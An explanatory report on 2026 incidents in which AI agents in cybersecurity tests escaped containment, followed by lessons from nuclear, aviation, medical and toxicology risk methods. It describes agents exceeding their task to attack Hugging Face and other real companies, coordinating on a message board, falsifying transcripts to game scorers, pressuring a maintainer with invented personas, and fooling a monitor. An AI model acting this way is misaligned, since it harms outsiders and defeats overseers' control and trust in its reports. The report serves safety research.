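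METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity filters.

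Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories and some other private data, part of which they put in public datasets. According to OpenAI, the activity did not affect its own customers' data.

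The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused and called the attack unethical.

Hugging Face noticed the agents first, cut off their access on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI led staff to agents that were breaking into the company's research systems, and on 20 July they connected this activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

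### Anthropic, the UK institute and a German wiki

The announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it had found by the next day. In four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

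In the fourth incident, from January, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The report counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 11% to 35%, assuming that the runs were independent. But one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the true uncertainty is wider.

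In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Outside researchers uncovered another OpenAI case. On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts, dating back to mid-May, by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it did not disclose the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared. Engadget also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had known about it for weeks.

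Later that month, researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack. According to the AI Incident Database, they found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. OpenAI replied that this was consistent with activity it was already investigating.

### How long detection took

| Incident | First known activity | Recognised by the developer or tester | Delay | How it came to light |
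|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | April for the earliest | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest | OpenAI's announcement prompted a search |
| OpenAI agents on DSEwiki | Mid-May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters | Less than 16 weeks | Outside researchers published the evidence |
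| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face noticed, then an OpenAI alarm led staff to the source |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A security tool flagged unusual outgoing data |

For Hugging Face, the delay is nine days counted from the break-in, or 69 counted from the first message in May. AISI was quickest, stopping every run within about an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the test.

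Asbestos disease develops slowly, but in these incidents the harm was immediate and was recorded in writing as it happened. Nobody with the authority to act had read and understood the record. This is a new kind of latency, caused partly by the size of the records. METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years to read them all.

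Reading a sample of runs would save time but miss most small incidents. A random 10% sample would give reviewers a 34% chance of finding at least one of the four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident, and only a 10% chance of finding an incident confined to one run. Developers therefore use AI models to search everything, but these can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor on its main incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated.

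The other cause is that usually only the developer has the records. When Anthropic contacted the affected companies in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Outsiders could piece together the wiki case because the site kept a public edit history. If an agent leaves no public trace and the victim does not notice, nobody else will learn of the incident unless the developer finds and chooses to report it.

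Developers can shorten this kind of latency, which was impossible with mesothelioma. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour after learning what had happened. Quick detection is also not enough by itself. People investigated an alert on 27 June, correctly identified the message board and let the test continue.

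Understanding what the models had done took longer still. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Its research model had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which Anthropic treated as an encouraging sign. By 9 September, Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts and concluded that they had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation. It also concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

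### Limits of the outside investigation

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They describe the company's staff as forthcoming, and OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreed questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI responded, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The last two are especially important for judging whether the next model would do the same thing.

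OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the investigation's general scope and terms. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also says it worried that the report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

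The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had lied.

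Some of the transcripts were also unreliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples METR found were small experiments aimed at fooling the automated scorer, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report says that no such attempt OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

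### What the incidents tested

The incidents most clearly disproved the claim that the sandbox would contain agents. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but agents escaped before and after the July repairs. OpenAI had also intended these agents to have no contact with each other, but they did. Both assurances were testable and proved false without a catastrophe.

OpenAI had not made an equally clear claim about loss of control. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as subjects for research. Because the framework had set no limit on loss-of-control risk, the events of July could not contradict one.

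The cybersecurity threshold is easier to compare with what happened. At the framework's highest level, "Critical", a model could plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents found new vulnerabilities, developed exploits and successfully attacked "hardened production environments". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. In August, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra-class models might have such capabilities. People could disagree about whether the July models reached the Critical level, because the threshold describes what a model can do, and the attacks involved hundreds of agents working together with a great deal of computing power.

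The label mattered because the framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. For models below that level, OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so a rule about release gave little protection against what that model might do during testing.

The incident barely tested OpenAI's monitoring, because the company was not monitoring the models' reasoning during these evaluations. It also did not test the safeguards on OpenAI's products. In later experiments, the company found that its usual product instructions and software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

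UK AISI had not tried to keep its agents off the internet, so its incident contradicted a different assumption, that models with alignment training would leave real people alone without being told to. It admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's failure was in testing before release. It says its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Shortly after the incidents, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

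### Warning shots or contained failures?

McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, sees the Hugging Face breach as mainly a failure of containment, and thinks the basic security practices of the past three decades still determine the outcome. Good evidence supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and many of the OpenAI agents had impossible tasks. The models were trying to pass tests rather than to harm people. OpenAI calls the circumstances rare and unexpected, and Anthropic believes that properly cutting off the test environments from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

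OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", and there are reasons to take this seriously. Models from two developers behaved in broadly similar ways in tests run by three organisations, so the circumstances cannot have been extremely rare. Testing without safeguards is normal because developers want to know the most a model can do, so any danger from such tests will recur with each new model unless the tests become more secure.

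The claim that the agents were just doing their assigned tasks is also only partly true. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to gather information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those with little time left. Anthropic found nothing like this in its incidents, which all involved agents working alone.

Most of the safeguards that limited the damage belonged to third parties. Hugging Face shut the agents out, the public registry's security system removed Mythos 5's package, and a volunteer or employee on an open-source project rejected the malicious code. Many of OpenAI's agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. UK AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

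None of this shows that a catastrophe was close. OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and they wrote openly about it in their reasoning. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did try to hide its actions from people. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code, but AISI stopped it within days. An agent would need to avoid human attention for much longer to cause lasting harm. The incidents are strong evidence that models can escape a developer's control for days and will attack outsiders in pursuit of a score, but weak evidence about how often such an escape would end in mass harm, which takes further steps that nobody has yet observed.

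The incidents may also be weaker evidence about newer models. In Anthropic's re-creation of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems. Even a 30% rate would be alarming if the result did apply to them.

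### Changes since July

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while staff did smaller experiments. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test, the company now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the people who investigated the alert of 27 June would probably have had to stop the test.

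In August OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The company was still using its Preparedness Framework at the end of that month, and a group of senior safety staff oversaw it. The technical report added a procedure for responding to misalignment, but put it in a separate incident plan.

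Anthropic now tests its models before release on a deliberately misconfigured challenge like the ones that went wrong. It has also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Anthropic's agreement, unlike OpenAI's, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

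OpenAI knew about the wiki case before it became public, but decided on its own that the case was too similar to the others to mention. Estimating how often such incidents happen requires counting similar cases. After the case became public, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had promised to publish rules within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour.

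## Evidence other fields use when they cannot wait for failures

Near misses like those of 2026 are evidence about catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to turn them into an estimate. Aircraft designers, nuclear regulators, doctors and toxicologists have had to judge dangers before they could count enough failures. Their methods are most trustworthy where someone later compared the predictions with real failures. AI developers would find that step the hardest to copy.

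### Testing software for very rare failures

American aviation authorities want each critical system on an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours of flight. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that barely met this standard would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But the figure excludes software faults. The industry's guidelines for aircraft software set no failure rate, because their drafters concluded that no available method could establish one with enough confidence.

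Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much a flawless test is worth. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the testers began with no opinion about its failure rate. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. For even odds that a program will last a billion hours, testers must first watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, they would need three billion hours to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per billion hours.

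At NASA, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers could save time by running several copies until one failed:

| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
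|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a useful test would take longer.

Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent bugs first, and the remaining ones take longer to find and make less difference once fixed. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and testers would have to run the repaired program for a long time to rule that out.

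For more modest reliability targets, companies have predicted failure rates from tests that resembled real use, and later experience has confirmed the predictions. Some complex products have proved extremely reliable, but people learned this by operating many copies. Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

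AI developers can run far more copies of a system than aircraft makers could. A million copies of a model would complete a billion hours of operation in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheaper computing had already made very long simulated tests practical for ordinary software, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the method of judging the program's answers could be trusted. That doubt is greater for AI because models often recognise tests, and nobody has an automatic way to tell whether an action was a step towards a catastrophe.

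Running many copies of a model also lowers the acceptable failure rate per hour. If ten million copies worked around the clock, one catastrophe per billion hours would mean about 88 catastrophes a year. A convincing test would need tasks so close to real use that the model could not distinguish the two, and developers would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the model.

Developers could instead point to their record with earlier products. If a company's methods have succeeded all *n* times, and analysts began with no opinion about them, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which is far too low when failure would be catastrophic. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones.

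Another approach is to use two programs, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If each program fails once in 10,000 tries and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same try only once in 100 million. But experiments have found much smaller gains, because an input that is difficult for one program tends to be difficult for the other. The same problem probably arises when developers use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor Anthropic tried on its 2026 incidents accepted Mythos 5's argument that its targets were simulated.

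Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results, a company's record and other evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but nothing close to one failure in a billion hours. They suggested designing systems that do not need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and had to add separate safety mechanisms to reach a lower rate. An AI developer that followed this principle would assume that its model sometimes misbehaves, and would rely on barriers that work even when it does.

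### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The programme's analysts study events that did not damage the core and estimate how likely each one was to have led to core damage.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power while one of its two emergency generators is down for maintenance. The analysts take both facts as given and work out what else would have had to go wrong to damage the core. If the second generator fails to start once in 50 tries, and the operators then fail to restore power in time once in 20, the event had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing core damage. When a safety system was broken but was not needed, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage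 during the time the system was broken.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if its chance of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in a thousand. The highest-rated event on the list of significant precursors is a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. Analysts estimated that the fire had a 40% chance of leading to core damage.

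Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen:

accident rate ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ years of reactor operation.

According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), analysts in the programme's first study identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports that plants had filed between 1969 and 1979. The NRC published an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. With about 100 reactors, that would be an accident every two to six years.

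The nuclear industry's own safety institute reviewed the estimate and said it was thirty times too high, partly because it did not allow enough for operators improvising. After these and other comments, the NRC's contractors lowered it only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), the agency's research director wrote that the overall accident rate was the programme's least reliable result, because analysts had observed the early steps of each sequence but had to extrapolate the later ones. He had more confidence in the list of the most important events.

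Researchers have since compared precursor estimates with actual accidents. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 3.3 per 10,000 (95% interval 1 to 10). Their precursor estimate for American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level similar to what the plants' own risk models predicted. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since. But roughly 4,500 reactor-years without an accident rule out only rates above about 7 per 10,000, so the American record is consistent with the low estimate but doesn't confirm it.

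The risk models are also incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models left out 30% of the non-negligible precursors that occurred in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Analysts learned that these events were possible when they happened, and could then add them to the models.

Precursors are useful only if people act on them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The NRC later rated the event at 1 in 1,000. The plant was running at only 9% power, and the operators closed off the valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators again cut back the emergency cooling. The President's Commission that investigated the accident listed Davis-Besse among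 several earlier warnings that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded.

The same method would give an AI estimate quite easily. Suppose that developers report ten serious incidents a year, each with the same chance of turning into a catastrophe:

| Chance that one incident leads to a catastrophe | Annual risk with 10 incidents | Annual risk with 20 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 18% |
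| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Overlooking half the incidents would roughly halve the estimate, but a mistake about the conditional probability could easily change it tenfold. After an escape like the one in July 2026, the agents might still have to stay hidden for weeks, acquire the means to cause mass harm and overcome people's attempts to stop them. If each of these three steps has a one-in-ten chance, the conditional probability is 1 in 1,000. Reasonable people could also put the chance of each step at one in five, which gives 1 in 125, or one in twenty, which gives 1 in 8,000. Nuclear analysts can base much of their work on recorded failures of pumps, valves and generators, but nobody has a similar record for the later steps of an AI catastrophe.

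AI incidents would not all be equally likely to lead to catastrophe. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. If risk is similarly concentrated among AI incidents, the number of incidents is a poor measure of the total risk, and investigators should spend most of their time on the few worst ones.

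Sattison explains that the nuclear industry was in an unusually good position to start such a programme because the law already required plants to report safety failures, inspectors worked permanently at every site, and concealment carried severe penalties. He adds that analysts need mature risk models, stable reporting rules, and a way around companies' reluctance to share proprietary information. AI regulators have little of this yet, but they could still rank incidents and identify the safeguards that failed, which Minogue considered the most reliable use of the method.

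### Surrogate measures in medicine

Doctors call a proxy measurement a surrogate. In the 1980s they knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They prescribed drugs that could suppress the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this. Its investigators gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned those for whom it worked to continue with the drug or take a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

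The extra heartbeats were a warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs apparently also caused other, fatal disturbances of heart rhythm.

In the same year the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The hardest criterion to meet is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. If *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, this means

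P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their estimate of the chance of death, but in CAST it improved that estimate a great deal.

To check this condition, researchers must count the outcome that the surrogate is supposed to replace. For blood pressure, a 2016 analysis of 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants found that each reduction of 10 millimetres of mercury cut strokes by about 27%. Doctors can therefore predict fairly well what a similar drug will do, but a drug that works in a new way could cause harm that blood pressure does not reveal.

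AI developers use test scores as surrogates for what a model can do and how it will behave. One surrogate for capability has already proved misleading on a small scale, because AI helped people much more with written plans for a weapon than with the core laboratory tasks.

Alignment tests resemble the extra heartbeats more closely, because developers train models to do well on similar material. To meet Prentice's criterion, two models with the same score would have to misbehave equally often in real use, however their developers trained them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. If it has, the score improves more than behaviour does.

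Researchers could test this with minor harms, which are common enough to count. They could take several dozen models, record how each change in training altered the test scores, and compare this with the change in unauthorised actions per million real tasks. Developers have the necessary records, but would need to count incidents in the same way and share the results. Even a good match would leave some doubt about catastrophes. In CAST, the drugs reduced a common, mild disturbance while apparently causing a rarer, fatal one. Safety training could conceivably have a similarly uneven effect, reducing minor misbehaviour without preventing the severe kind.

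### Animal and mechanistic evidence

Toxicologists often judge a chemical before anyone has counted the people it has harmed. Hospitals and manufacturers use the gas ethylene oxide to sterilise medical equipment. In 1994 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, put it in the highest category, "carcinogenic to humans", although the agency considered the evidence from human cancer studies "limited".

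IARC had other evidence. Rats and mice that breathed the gas developed several kinds of tumour. Chemists knew that it reacts directly with DNA, and researchers had found chromosome damage in exposed workers' blood cells, with more damage at higher exposures. They had therefore observed an early step towards cancer in people without waiting for the disease. American regulators had acted even sooner, cutting the workplace limit from 50 parts per million to 1 in 1984.

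Later cancer counts have not settled whether ethylene oxide causes cancer in people. A study of about 18,000 American sterilisation workers found no overall excess of blood cancers compared with the general population, but men with higher exposures were more likely to die of certain blood cancers than men with lower exposures. IARC reviewed the gas again in 2009 and still called the human evidence limited, but kept it in the highest category of carcinogens.

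Results for other chemicals are a reason to trust animal evidence. Every known human carcinogen that scientists have tested adequately in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. In 1988 Bruce Allen, Kenny Crump and Annette Shipp compared 23 chemicals with both human and animal data and found that those more potent in animals also tended to be more potent in people.

Animal tests are less reliable as proof that a chemical will harm people, but knowing how the chemical causes harm in animals helps scientists judge which results to take seriously. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder tumours in rats at high doses. Scientists later traced the tumours to a deposit that forms in rat urine under conditions that do not occur in people, and in 1999 IARC withdrew its classification of saccharin as a possible human carcinogen.

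Animal tests also miss weak effects. A typical experiment has about 50 animals of each sex per dose group. If none of the 50 develops a tumour, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Toxicologists therefore use large doses and extrapolate to smaller ones, with the same difficulties as in estimating risks from low-dose radiation.

The closest equivalent to animal testing in AI research is deliberately training a model to misbehave, as in the experiments Anthropic cites in its August 2026 argument. Tools that read a model's internal activity could provide the evidence about mechanisms. But toxicologists could compare rats with people for dozens of chemicals, while AI researchers have only a few confirmed cases of models that became seriously misaligned without anyone intending it. To validate the method, they would have to check whether the deliberately trained models resembled the models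 in cases like those of 2026, both in behavior and in internal activity.

IARC's categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, but not how many cancers it causes. Researchers could similarly use experiments to show that a certain type of training can produce an AI model that deceives its monitors, without knowing how often ordinary training does so. That finding would justify precautions, but would not support a risk rating such as "low".

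### Safety cases and risk models for AI

Britain made safety cases a legal requirement for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to explain to the regulator why their own installation was safe, not just follow a list of rules. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model poses an acceptable risk of sabotage", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then see which part of the argument they disagree with.

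In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. The first type becomes harder to defend as models improve. Anthropic's August 2026 argument combines elements of the first three.

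A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a formality. AI developers could make the same mistake if they rely on their experience with earlier models, which covers far fewer years.

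Some researchers also want developers to publish quantitative risk models. In late 2025, SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The estimates, which include uncertainty ranges, come from human experts and from AI models standing in for experts.

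Cybercrime is a good place to start testing predictions because it is common. If a model predicts that AI will double the number of successful attacks of a certain kind, researchers can compare that with what insurers and police record over the next year, although they would still have to separate AI's effect from other causes. Accurate predictions would give some reason to trust the same modellers on rarer attacks. Models of engineered epidemics can't be checked this way, so the main benefit of publishing them is that critics can replace a disputed number and see how much the result changes.

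### Reporting laws and published evidence

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it covers have already caused harm. For example, theft of a model or loss of control over one counts if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but it also defines these incidents mainly by the harm they lead to.

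These definitions would exclude many useful near misses. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under the Californian law it would probably count only if the agents' behaviour met the condition on deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report failures of safety equipment even when nothing happens as a result. In 2024 they filed 165 reports, and the NRC found precursors in only a small share of them. A law meant to support precursor analysis would require developers to report every escape from a test environment and every serious failure of a monitor.

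California also keeps the individual reports confidential and plans to publish anonymised summaries. This may encourage candid reporting, but it would prevent outside researchers from estimating how close any particular incident came to a catastrophe.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks people are too eager to discuss verification and audits. In her view, companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore puts more weight on producing new evidence than on checking existing claims. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could judge the interpretation for themselves.

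She expects this to help companies learn from each other, because publications are the main way they find out about competitors' safety methods, and current ones usually lack the detail needed to copy a method. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster development, so they might choose a different balance between safety and speed. Publication would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators, who can go unnoticed when they state only that a risk is low.

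The last argument is particularly strong because so much of the evidence for Anthropic's ratings comes from reviews that outsiders cannot repeat. Cotra admits that companies' secrets and investigators' limited time make full openness impossible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but left out the prompts and code the investigators used.

Her argument about companies learning from each other conflicts with Anthropic's wish not to speed up its competitors, which was why Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment. Evidence that helps a competitor make its models safer may sometimes also help it make them more capable. Detailed results about biological weapons could also help attackers. These objections apply less to counts of monitoring failures, descriptions of incidents and the numerical assumptions behind a risk rating. Developers could publish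 most of those without revealing how to build a better model or a weapon.

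## Whether AI safety claims are as hard to refute as the old exposure limits

An AI developer's narrow claims can be much easier to refute than the old exposure limits. When Britain adopted its 2-fibre asbestos limit in 1969, nobody could refute it by studying people who had worked under it, because the limit allowed for 50 years of exposure and was new. By contrast, OpenAI repaired its test environment by 7 July 2026, and AI agents had escaped from it again within days. A developer's broadest claim, that a catastrophe is unlikely, is harder to refute because the most direct evidence against it would be the catastrophe itself.

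| Claim | Why outcome feedback was missing | Who held the data | What people measured instead | What moved the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's dust limits protect asbestos workers | Cancers took 20 to 40 years to appear, and sick workers left | Mainly the manufacturers | Lung scarring in current workers | Counts of cancer deaths, then public pressure |
| The first radiation limits prevent injury | Cancers took years or decades to appear | Hospitals, laboratories and the radium company, until outside doctors examined its workers | Reddened skin, then radium in the body | Illness among dial painters and radiologists, and mutations in fruit flies |
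| Low radiation doses carry a small risk, proportional to dose | The extra cancers were too few to distinguish from others | Mostly public research bodies | Cancers at higher doses | Larger studies refined the estimate, and a presidential order reopened the rules |
| An AI model is below a biological-weapon threshold | Nobody knows of an attack that AI made possible | Developers and a few outside researchers | Test scores, written plans and harmless laboratory work | Models did too well on tests for Anthropic to rule out the danger |
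| Misalignment poses a "very low" risk | No catastrophe has occurred, and models might hide misbehaviour | Developers | Alignment tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models | The incidents of 2026 |
| Test environments contain AI agents | Harm occurred, but nobody with authority had read and understood the records | Developers, some victims and a public wiki | Checks on the environment before use | Hugging Face noticed a break-in, and developers searched their records |

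### Measuring what appears first

The people who set the asbestos and X-ray limits based them on the harm they could see early, but exposure below those limits turned out to cause cancer. AI developers also began with what was quickest to measure, such as answers to written questions. These measurements may overestimate the danger rather than underestimate it, because models helped beginners more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

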